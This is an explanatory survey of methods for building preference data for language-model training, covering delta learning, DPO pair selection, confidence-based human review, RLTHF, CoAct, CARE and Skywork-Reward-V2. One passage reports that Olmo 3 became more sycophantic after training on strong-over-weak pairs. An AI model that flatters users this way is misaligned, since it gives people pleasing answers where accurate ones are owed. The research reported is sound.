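The Qwen pairing comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when it could already write something as good as the better one. Olmo 3's training used the same idea by pairing a strong model with a weak one.

Geng and colleagues tested a small Llama model that put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. Imitating responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two taught the model to add more headings rather than to write three, so the average rose to 81.1 and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the ranking lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged.

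Pairing responses from a larger and a smaller model can improve general quality without labelling each pair. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the Tülu 3 preference data instead, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the 3-billion-parameter model's response above the smaller model's 80.5% of the time.

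They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the true direction. Suppose the two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, while the student already has 0.8. Training pushes the student towards the first teacher and away from the second. The net push along the true direction is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which helps the student even though it is better than both teachers. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in a high-dimensional space these sideways pushes rarely line up with the student's own errors. The sideways pushes do build up if training goes on too long.

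The gap in quality between the two responses has to be large enough, and they can't both be much better than the student's own. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance rose until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training, so the student was probably learning to avoid good answers. The average gap is only a rough guide. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 1.0 and still did poorly, perhaps because the average combined a few huge gaps with many near ties.

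Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found similar effects in models that reason step by step. They used increasingly capable models to write the chosen solutions and the same model throughout to write the rejected ones. Results on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed, but results on science and code improved steadily. A judge model then rated the solutions, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in rated quality did at least as well as training on all 16,500. Whether the final answers were right mattered little. Training on any of the four combinations of right and wrong answers raised the mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

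DPO can do well with a fixed pairing because it starts from a competent model that mainly needs a direction to improve in. A reward model, however, has to score responses from any source. If all its training pairs set Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B, it can get most labels right by recognising which model wrote each response, without learning what makes an answer good. Melikidze and colleagues, too, attribute the reward model's weaker results to the lack of variety. With SimPO and another alternative to DPO, the fixed pairing also did worse than choosing the two responses at random.

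DPO also has a drawback, since it amplifies any difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. The extra sycophancy in Olmo 3 after training on strong-over-weak pairs may be an example. To look for such side effects with little annotation, people could compare a few hundred pairs from a fixed pairing and say why they prefer one response.

### Close calls or clear ones

In theory, a label is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards. In the ibuprofen example, the estimated rewards give A a 55% chance of beating B and a 93% chance of beating D, so a label comparing A with B gives nearly four times as much information about the size of the reward gap as one comparing A with D. But labels comparing A with B would be noisy, and it would take nearly 400 of them to establish the winner with 95% confidence.

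A reward model may be able to use such labels because it can average the noise over many different pairs. InfoMax's better result on RewardBench 2 fits this explanation. But closeness alone isn't enough, since double Thompson sampling had even closer pairs and did badly on both tests.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult pairs harm DPO. They trained models on half of a dataset and measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. A pair is difficult if its loss is high, which happens when the model scores the two responses about equally or ranks them opposite to the label. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 15.5% after DPO on all the pairs and 25.3% after DPO on the easier half. For Mistral-7B, the win rates were 12.5% and 28.9%. Longer answers accounted for some of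 the gains, but the gains remained large after a correction for length.

Gao and colleagues think the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In their tests, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, which they take as evidence that mislabelling wasn't the main problem. That test can detect labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are nearly random, because they stay nearly random when reversed. The increase with model size could also mean that larger models cope better with noise.

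Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, which is to keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO reward gap. Labels that least match the model's implicit rewards tend to produce the largest DPO gradients. On UltraFeedback, the selected tenth gave a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.5% for a random tenth and 16.8% for the full set. For reward models trained on Anthropic's human-labelled HH data, the selected tenth gave 70.5% accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for all the data.

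These two methods rank pairs by the same quantity, since the loss rises as the gap shrinks, but Gao and colleagues discard the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep. Qi and colleagues count a negative gap as smaller than zero, so the pairs they select may not be close calls. If their selecting model ranks the rejected response higher in at least 10% of pairs, every pair they select will be one of these. Some would be labelling mistakes, and others would be pairs the model has yet to learn to rank correctly.

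For DPO, the evidence for dropping these pairs is stronger, with gains of about 10 to 16 points compared with about 2. Qi and colleagues tested Gao's method as a baseline and beat it, but they describe it as a different rule and gave it only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept half. Gao and colleagues have no results for reward models, so Qi's advice may still hold there.

Newer work offers some support for close pairs. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better prompts raise the quality of the rejected responses and so narrow the gap between them and the chosen ones, which keeps the pairs informative. This argument applies only once the model has learned to tell the clear pairs apart, because every pair has a DPO reward gap of zero at the start of training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured closeness by the difference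 between language models' ratings. DPO did worse as the ratings got closer, but the closest pairs became useful when the model was trained to imitate the chosen response instead. Imitation makes little use of the comparison, so this result would be a poor reason to pay someone to compare two nearly equal answers.

Much of the dispute comes from measuring closeness in different ways. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the gaps in a separate reward model's scores and the gaps that DPO computes from the language model. A pair that is easy for a pharmacist to judge can still be hard for the language model to rank. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, therefore select the pairs whose gap in the language model falls furthest short of the gap in the separate reward model. If the reward model scores A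 2.6 points above D and the language model's gap is zero, the shortfall is 2.6. If the language model's gap is already 2.5, the shortfall is only 0.1. Their rule did better than using either gap alone.

These experiments show which labelled pairs train a model best, but not which pairs need a human label. A judge model would almost certainly prefer A to D, and a $5 human label on that pair would rarely differ. For DPO, a developer could let a model label the clear pairs and save human labels for pairs like A and C, where the gap is probably wide but the reward model could be badly wrong about one response.

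## Deciding when a model's label needs human review

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes confidence-based review as the dominant way to decide which labels people should check. The model labels everything, and people review its low-confidence labels. The confidence threshold for review depends on what a review costs, how much harm a wrong label does, and how often reviewers are wrong.

### The deferral rule

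Let p be the chance that the model's label is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer's label is wrong, L the cost of a wrong label and c the price of a review. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of p × L. Replacing it with the reviewer's has an expected cost of c + h × L. Review pays when the loss it avoids exceeds its price:

(p − h) × L > c, or p > h + c / L

With a $2 review, a $20 cost per wrong label and 5% human error, the cutoff is 0.05 + 2/20, or 15%.

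| Model's chance of error | Cost of keeping the label | Cost of reviewing it | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 | $3 | −$2 |
| 15% | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| 30% | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| 50% | $10 | $3 | $7 |

Chow analysed this trade-off for pattern recognition in 1970. For language models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if the reviewer is always right, the best policy is to ask a person whenever the model's confidence is below 1 − c/L, which is 90% at these prices. Allowing for human error lowers this cutoff to 85%. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on the examples that confuse the model, so the human error rate h should be measured on such examples. If h were 20%, the cutoff would fall to 70%.

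The cost of a wrong label is the hardest number to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for content moderation from the customers a company would lose through undetected errors. By their figures, a review cost about 64% as much as a mistake, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only when a label had at least a 64% chance of being wrong. Their own formula halves this cutoff to 32% because it counts each error twice, as a cost if missed and a saving if caught.

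In training data, systematic labeling errors do more harm than random ones, which tend to average out.

### Checking the model's confidence

To apply the rule, developers need to estimate the chance that the model's label is wrong, and the easiest way is to use the model itself. They can read the probability it assigns to the label, ask it to state its confidence, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Any of these works if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 85% of the labels it gives with 85% confidence are correct.

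To check calibration, a developer draws a random sample of the model's labels, has people label the same examples carefully, and groups the results by confidence. Suppose 1,000 checks give the following results:

| Model's confidence | Labels checked | Actually right | Decision from stated confidence | Decision from measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 88% | Keep | Keep |
| 90% | 250 | 80% | Keep | Review |
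| 70% | 150 | 66% | Review | Review |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of labels, is about 7 percentage points. This gap matters only where it changes a decision. The model is overconfident even in the top group, but its error rate there is below the 15% cutoff. In the middle group, each label left unreviewed costs an extra $1 on average. The sample also has to be large enough to show whether an error rate near the cutoff is above or below it. With 250 checks, an error rate of 20% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so it can only just be distinguished from 15%.

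Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant. A constant of 1.5 would turn 95%, 90% and 70% into 88%, 81% and 64%, close to the measured rates. As *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out, this correction needs held-out true labels. It also leaves the ranking of labels by confidence unchanged, so it can't help if the model is about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

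Models differ a lot in how informative their confidence is. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared models that applied codes to educational material. For Claude Opus, agreement was 54 points higher on its most confident labels than on its least confident ones. Gemini Flash gave over 91% of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or more, and its confidence carried little information below 0.9. GPT-4o's confidence was informative but never went above 0.9, so a cutoff at 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person.

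A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on stored human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, films and toxic comments. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A developer should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of task.

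The same experiment gives a reason not to let the model decide when to escalate. When the prompt stated the expected accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B escalated most cases only when that accuracy was below about 56%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was below 91%. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning helped, and GPT-5-mini then made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. A developer with calibrated confidence scores can avoid the remaining errors by applying the formula in one line of code.

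Another option is to train a separate predictor of the model's mistakes. Bachar and colleagues used a small regression model that combined the probabilities of the possible labels, the labeling model's stated confidence and its reports of inconclusive evidence, then calibrated the result. They left out signals from step-by-step reasoning because asking for it inflated the labeling model's confidence and worsened calibration.

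Some developers can't put a price on a mistake but know what error rate they can accept. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, choose the cheapest cutoff that passes this test on a random sample:

error rate in the sample + 1.645 × standard error ≤ target

With 500 checks and a target error rate of 5%, a cutoff that leaves 3% of the final labels wrong passes because the upper bound on its error rate is 4.3%. A cutoff that leaves 4% wrong fails because its upper bound is 5.4%. If the sample resembles the rest of the data, the chosen cutoff keeps the true error rate below the target with about 95% probability.

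Zeng and colleagues combined one model's labels with "human" labels on a set of logic puzzles. This saved 44% of the annotation cost when they measured the model's confidence by the probabilities of the words it generated, but only 1% when they used the confidence it stated. The human labels were the benchmark's stored answers, and the savings don't count the labels needed to set the confidence cutoff.

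### RLTHF and the most contradictory labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for errors without using the labelling model's confidence. They train a reward model on its labels and search for the labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. The method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, following a short description of the task.
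2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The reward model scores every pair again, and the pairs are ranked by the reward of the response GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected.
4. The labels with the most negative gaps are flipped automatically.
5. People label the next most contradictory pairs.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels with wide positive gaps, and the process repeats from step 3.

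The boundary between flipping a label and asking a person is the "reflection point". If the ranked gaps fall steeply and then flatten out at +2, the method treats labels above +2 as reliable and puts the reflection point at −2. It flips a label with a gap of −3 because it treats that gap as strong evidence that the label is wrong, just as a gap of +3 is strong evidence that a label is right. A person checks a label with a gap of −1.9.

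That reasoning can fail on justified exceptions. Suppose GPT-4o usually picks detailed answers, but in one emergency it rightly picked an answer that only told the user to call an ambulance. A reward model that has learned to score detailed answers higher would give this label a very negative gap, and the method would reverse it without human review.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In a random quarter of each dataset, people labeled 4% of the pairs per round. The final reward model then labeled the rest. Human labels for about 9,700 pairs, or 6% of the full HH dataset, raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, labels for about 6,500 pairs, or 7%, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

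They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
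| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human annotations" in this experiment were existing labels from the two datasets, and no one labelled anything new. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of HH and 20% of the summaries. They treated the altered labels as correct throughout the experiment. DPO had a win rate of 55.7% with the altered HH labels and 51.0% with the originals, so the flips probably removed more errors than they added.

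Cleaning the labels also made the test easier for RLTHF, because a reward model can predict labels cleaned by another reward model more easily than it can predict what people chose. The cleaning required every human label in the dataset. The 6–7% figure is therefore the share of cleaned labels that RLTHF needed in a simulation. A developer who hires annotators will get noisy labels, especially on the contradictory pairs that RLTHF sends them.

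The comparison with random human labels doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because RLTHF also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many GPT-4o labels with middling gaps, and the random version did neither. Those two steps made a large difference in a separate test on HH, which began with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini. The reward model's accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds it was 87.7% with the full method, but only 75.8% with targeted human labels and neither step. With no human labels, it was 75.7%. A few thousand corrections apparently have little effect among the model's labels unless the developer gives them extra weight or removes the doubtful labels around them.

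### CoAct and agreement among sampled answers

CoAct (Xu, Parmar and colleagues), which mixes oracle labels with a model's own, estimates confidence from how often the model's answers agree. The model answers each question eight times. CoAct then pairs a response that has the most common final answer, as the chosen response, with one that has the least common answer, as the rejected response. If six of the eight answers are 12, the agreement is 6/8. For mathematics, pairs with an agreement of at least 4/8 count as high-agreement.

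Half of the 300 checks in each round go to the pairs with the lowest agreement. The other half go to high-agreement pairs whose questions look unusual, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The method represents each question by the model's internal activations, measures its distance from the nearest question that the model is known to have answered correctly, and sends the most distant questions to the oracle. The remaining high-agreement pairs keep the model's own labels, and the model also writes new questions similar to those it got right.

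In the fourth round for Llama3-8B, the search for unusual questions selected high-agreement pairs that were wrong 83–87% of the time. Selecting the least consistent pairs from the same group found errors 70–74% of the time, and random selection found them far less often.

The table shows accuracy after each round, first with 300 random oracle labels per round and then with CoAct. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains competition problems, and WebInstruct contains physics questions.

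| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 25.3 / 32.0 | 28.1 / 37.6 | 31.3 / 40.6 | 34.6 / 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 11.4 / 8.5 | 11.8 / 10.9 | 11.9 / 13.2 | 12.1 / 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 7.1 / 11.5 | 4.7 / 15.4 | 5.1 / 13.8 | 9.6 / 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 92.4 / 93.4 | 93.5 / 94.8 | 94.1 / 95.0 | 93.6 / 94.8 |
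| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 68.8 / 73.9 | 69.3 / 74.4 | 69.4 / 75.6 | 70.9 / 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 37.7 / 44.2 | 40.2 / 50.4 | 42.4 / 52.8 | 44.1 / 54.0 |

CoAct was ahead everywhere by the fourth round, but it did worse than random selection for two rounds on MATH with Llama3-8B. That model solved fewer than 5% of the problems at the start, so its most common answer was often wrong. Xu, Parmar and colleagues suggest that its labels for its own responses were too noisy to help. CoAct also slightly trailed two other active learning methods in the first round on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B.

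Most of CoAct's lead came from the model's labels rather than from a better choice of what to check. The rival methods trained only on oracle labels. When Xu, Parmar and colleagues removed the model's labels and the new questions from CoAct, Llama3-8B reached 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, below the best rival's 39.4%, 13.1% and 14.9%. Splitting the checks this way seems to help only when the developer also trains on the unchecked labels, since that is when an undetected confident error does harm.

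Because GPT-5 acted as the oracle, these results don't show how well human reviewers would do. The method also needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for the ibuprofen question, where eight responses would all be worded differently. A developer could instead sample several verdicts from the judge model on the same pair, although a judge with a fixed preference for longer answers would give the same verdict every time.

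### Confident errors

Confidence-based review can only find mistakes in labels that the model gave with low confidence. RLTHF has a similar weakness. If GPT-4o consistently favors longer answers, the reward model learns to favor them too and gives the mislabeled pairs large positive reward gaps, so they enter the next round as reliable training data. In RLTHF, a user also checks this high-gap region, looking at under 0.1% of the pairs, but Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues designed the check to catch a judge that has badly misunderstood the task.

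Asking several models doesn't fully solve the problem. *IFRS Compliance Verification* notes that the standard methods for combining labels assume that labellers make mistakes independently, but language models share training data and often make the same mistakes. When they do, the combined label can favour the wrong answer.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how confident errors can grow during reinforcement learning. Their models answer each mathematics problem eight times and get a reward for every answer that matches the label, or the majority answer if there is no label. If the majority is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer and discourages the right one, which makes the wrong majority larger next time. Performance rose at first and then collapsed as the majority answers became less accurate. When they excluded wrong majority answers from training,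 performance stayed stable.

Some of these mistakes are worth more to correct than others. In this kind of training, each answer's influence depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a true label by how much it changes the advantages:

corrective advantage gap = √(sum of (true advantage − advantage under the majority label)²)

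Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15. If 15 is correct, the majority label gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each right answer −1.29. The true label reverses all the signs, and the gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.7. If all eight answers are wrong, the true label gives every answer an advantage of zero, and the gap is only 2.8. Correcting the label then stops the model from learning a mistake, but there is no right answer among the eight to reinforce.

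Calculating the gap requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the second estimates the gap for answers that are probably wrong. Their method, CARE, keeps the 10–25% of majority answers that seem most reliable, obtains true labels for the 20% of problems with the largest predicted gaps, and discards the rest. The true labels were answers already stored in a public dataset. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

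| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, where answers varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true labels, where responses were least probable | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

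Choosing labels by uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, and neither was much better than buying no labels. Both left wrong majority answers in the 80% of the data they didn't select. Discarding doubtful labels explains part of CARE's advantage, because the other selection methods also improved when training used only their true labels. If a developer can't afford to check a doubtful label, discarding it may be better than keeping it.

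CARE's classifiers, like CoAct's search for unusual questions, learn from labels that people have already checked. If people check only cases that look suspicious, the classifiers learn little about errors that don't look suspicious, so some cases have to be chosen for human review at random.

Suppose a judge model labels 100,000 pairs, 10,000 with low confidence and 90,000 with high confidence. Of the low-confidence labels, 30% are wrong, compared with 4% of the high-confidence ones. Reviewing all the low-confidence labels costs $20,000 and reduces their errors from 3,000 to about 500. But the 3,600 errors among the high-confidence labels remain, and these were more than half of the original total.

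Suppose that 3,000 of the 3,600 errors come from 5,000 questions about drug interactions. A random check of 500 confident labels would find about 20 errors, about 17 of them on drug interactions. The developer could then review all 5,000 questions. Because 60% of these labels are wrong, each review would gain an average of $9 at the earlier prices, or $45,000 in total.

Applied to each label separately, the deferral rule would exclude that random check. The confident labels have an average error rate of 4%, far below the 15% cutoff, so the 500 reviews cost about $1,100 more than they save. But the rule includes only the benefit of correcting the label under review, not what the correction reveals about other labels. Random checks also provide the data for testing calibration and estimating the overall error rate.

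### Review as a safeguard and a source of labels

In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use human review for both purposes in a system they built for the furniture retailer Wayfair. The task is to decide whether a photo can be a product's main image, which means checking it against 11 rules, such as containing no added text and showing enough of the product's front.

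For each photo, the system can accept the answer of a cheap model, pay for a slower model that reasons first, or ask a person. A small neural network estimates the chance that each model is right and the chance that both are wrong. A photo goes to a person if the chance of a double failure is too high or if neither model is likely enough to be right. Otherwise the reasoning model gets the photo only if:

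chance that the reasoning model is right − chance that the cheap model is right > price of the extra reasoning

Suppose the system uses the reasoning model only when that model's chance of being right is at least 4 percentage points higher than the cheaper model's. It would use the reasoning model if the chances were 86% and 80% respectively, but keep the cheaper model's answer if they were 78% and 80%. At Wayfair, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the reasoning model did worse on several of the rules. It was therefore not the safe fallback that most earlier systems of this kind assume.

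| Method | Accuracy | Share reviewed by people | Reasoning cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning model only | 69.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect choice between the two models | 79.1% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Review by stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Differential Reasoning Router | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

Even a perfect choice between the models would leave about a fifth of the photos wrong, so some human review is unavoidable. The router is only very slightly more accurate than stated confidence, and its clearer gain is in saving computation. Lyu and colleagues count every reviewed photo as correct, and the router sent more photos to people, which raises its overall accuracy. On the photos the models handled alone, accuracy was about 78.0% with the router and 77.5% with stated confidence.

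The router found the difficult photos. Among those it sent to people, the cheap model was right 40% of the time and the reasoning model 34%. But the models still had error rates of 20% or more on the photos left to them, which would justify review at the $2 and $20 prices used earlier. Those photos weren't reviewed because the target was to send only about 20% of photos to people. When reviewers' time is fixed, the cutoff has to rise until they can handle the number of reviews, even if the deferral rule recommends more.

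The reviewed photos can become training data for the models and the router, and the developer can relax the cutoffs as both improve. Lyu and colleagues describe this loop but didn't test it. They trained their router on 6,550 photos that people had labelled before the launch and used another 1,403 to set the cutoffs. Choosing photos for review by stated confidence needed only the 1,403, so the router makes most sense for a company that already has the labels. When retraining the router, the developer should add some randomly chosen photos, because the models fail far more often on the reviewed photos than on the rest.

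Reviews can also expose faults in the instructions. Both models failed together on 6–17% of photos for five rules that call for subjective judgement, such as whether the product is the main focus of the photo, but never for the six objective rules. One listing offered a two-piece bedding set, but the photo seemed to show three pieces. A reviewer can settle that case, but similar photos will still need review unless someone clarifies the rule. Bachar and colleagues' moderation system makes this distinction by letting the model mark the evidence as inconclusive, which sends the case to a senior reviewer, or mark the case as not covered by the policy, which prompts a policy change.

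## Extending a small set of human labels to millions of examples

A reviewer's correction normally changes one label, but it can also affect examples that nobody reviews. Suppose a pharmacist compares two answers about ibuprofen and prefers the one that asks which blood-pressure tablets the user takes. The developer could give this comparison to a judge model as a worked example for comparing answers about naproxen, a similar drug. The developer could also train a reward model on it and use that model to filter or relabel other pairs, as RLTHF does. They could keep it for validation, since a reward model that ranks the pharmacist's pair wrongly probably needs more pairs about drug interactions. They could also generate synthetic pairs from it.

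### Eight rounds with human labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined the first three uses. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Every pair already had a label, often from a model, and they had to find out which labels to trust.

Language models first described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge the responses. People then checked labels from a starting set of 80,000 pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves, so these count as human labels. Each of the eight rounds then went as follows:

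1. Train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the model labels, and keep the version that agrees best with the human labels.
2. For every human-labelled pair, calculate p, the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice.
3. Retrieve the k most similar pairs from the unchecked pool, using embeddings of the conversation and the description.
4. For each retrieved pair, find up to eight similar human-labelled pairs and show them to several judge models. Each judge answers more than once, and a vote combines their answers.
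5. Add the judges' labels to the training data and any new human labels to the validation set.

The number of neighbours depends on how badly the reward model did:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Suppose there are 1,000 human-labelled pairs and the reward model ranks 200 of them wrongly.

| Probability given to the person's choice | Human-labelled pairs | Neighbours for each | Pairs retrieved |
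|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

The 200 errors supply nearly half of the next batch. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule can find mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence, because a person has already labeled a similar pair differently. It can't find mistakes on pairs unlike any in the human-labeled set.

### The automatic second stage

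The eight rounds covered just under a million pairs. Liu and colleagues filtered the rest without new human labels, using the best reward model from the first stage and a second reward model trained only on the human labels. The judges looked at a pair only if the first-stage model gave its existing label a probability of 50% or less, and they again saw similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. A pair stayed in the data only if the human-trained model agreed with its existing label and either the first-stage model or the judges did too.

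An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back, which raised the average to 88.6.

The gains carried over to language models trained with the new reward model. After reinforcement learning with it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of open-ended answers, compared with 34.4 when trained with an older Skywork reward model more than three times as large.

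The judges, voting together, scored 86.0 on the reward model tests. They beat the 8-billion-parameter model where answers could be checked but did worse than it on most tests of general preference. A developer might therefore suspect that the reward model had just learned to copy the judges and that the human labels added little.

### How much the human labels added

In the first round, Liu and colleagues compared different ways of filtering the same random sample of unchecked pairs. Filtering by judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points over the starting data, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points, although people who worked without search engines and other aids achieved much less in a separate test. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points, less than half the gain from human filtering, but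 the same human labels can guide any number of judgements.

Repeating the full comparison for all eight rounds would have taken too long because each round depends on the one before. But Liu and colleagues did run a simpler version without human guidance, in which the best reward model and the judges did all the filtering.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
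| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

One round with human guidance did about as well as eight without it. Reversing discarded labels added 4 points by the eighth round with human guidance but almost nothing without it, presumably because reversal helps only if the filter has correctly identified the wrong labels. A human check of a random sample supports this explanation. People agreed with 92% of the reversals that the pipeline's two reward models made together, compared with 60% for two older reward models. For the labels that the filters kept, agreement was 86% and 71%.

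The version without human guidance still benefited from it indirectly, because it used the pairs that the human-guided rounds had retrieved and apparently the same reward models. The gap in the table may therefore understate what the human labels contributed. But most of the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's judges are much stronger, so filtering by judges alone would probably add more than 0.1 points now.

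More data did not make up for poor labels. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the reward model. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, but those pairs had come through the whole pipeline, so producing them also required the human labels that guided it.

### What the human labels cost

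Liu and colleagues don't give an exact number of human labels, but their figures put the human share of the 26 million pairs at roughly 0.3% to 2%. The upper end comes from their report that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The lower end comes from their report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

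They estimate that each human label cost $0.10 to $0.70, so 100,000 would cost $10,000 to $70,000. That is well below Lambert's range of $1 to more than $10, and some of the annotators were members of the research team who worked without extra pay. The total cost has three parts:

cost = human labels × price + judge labels × price + automatically filtered pairs × price

Liu and colleagues assume prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. Their own example for a budget of $50,000 runs out of money before the last part, but a split that fits would be:

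| Type of label | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50,000 | $25,000 |
| Judge, guided by human examples | 300,000 | $15,000 |
| Automatic filtering | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |

At $10 per human label, the same $25,000 would buy only 2,500 labels. The pipeline's results don't show whether that would be enough to guide it, but other systems have started with even fewer.

### Human labels in the prompt or in the weights

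Galatolo and Beloucif used a small classifier to extend 500 human labels to 50,000 pairs, a human share of 1%. The classifier works from the language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while reading a response. With DPO, training on the classifier's 50,000 labels beat training on the 500 human labels for four of five models. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, won 47% of comparisons against the version trained on human labels and lost 29%.

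None of the models prompted as judges did better than chance on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, even though the classifier could find a signal in their activations. DPO was also more sensitive to the classifier's errors than the other training methods. Label smoothing, which treats every label as less than certain, partly offset this sensitivity. For the smallest model, it cut the share of comparisons lost to a model trained on all 50,000 original labels from 63% to 33%, mostly by turning losses into ties.

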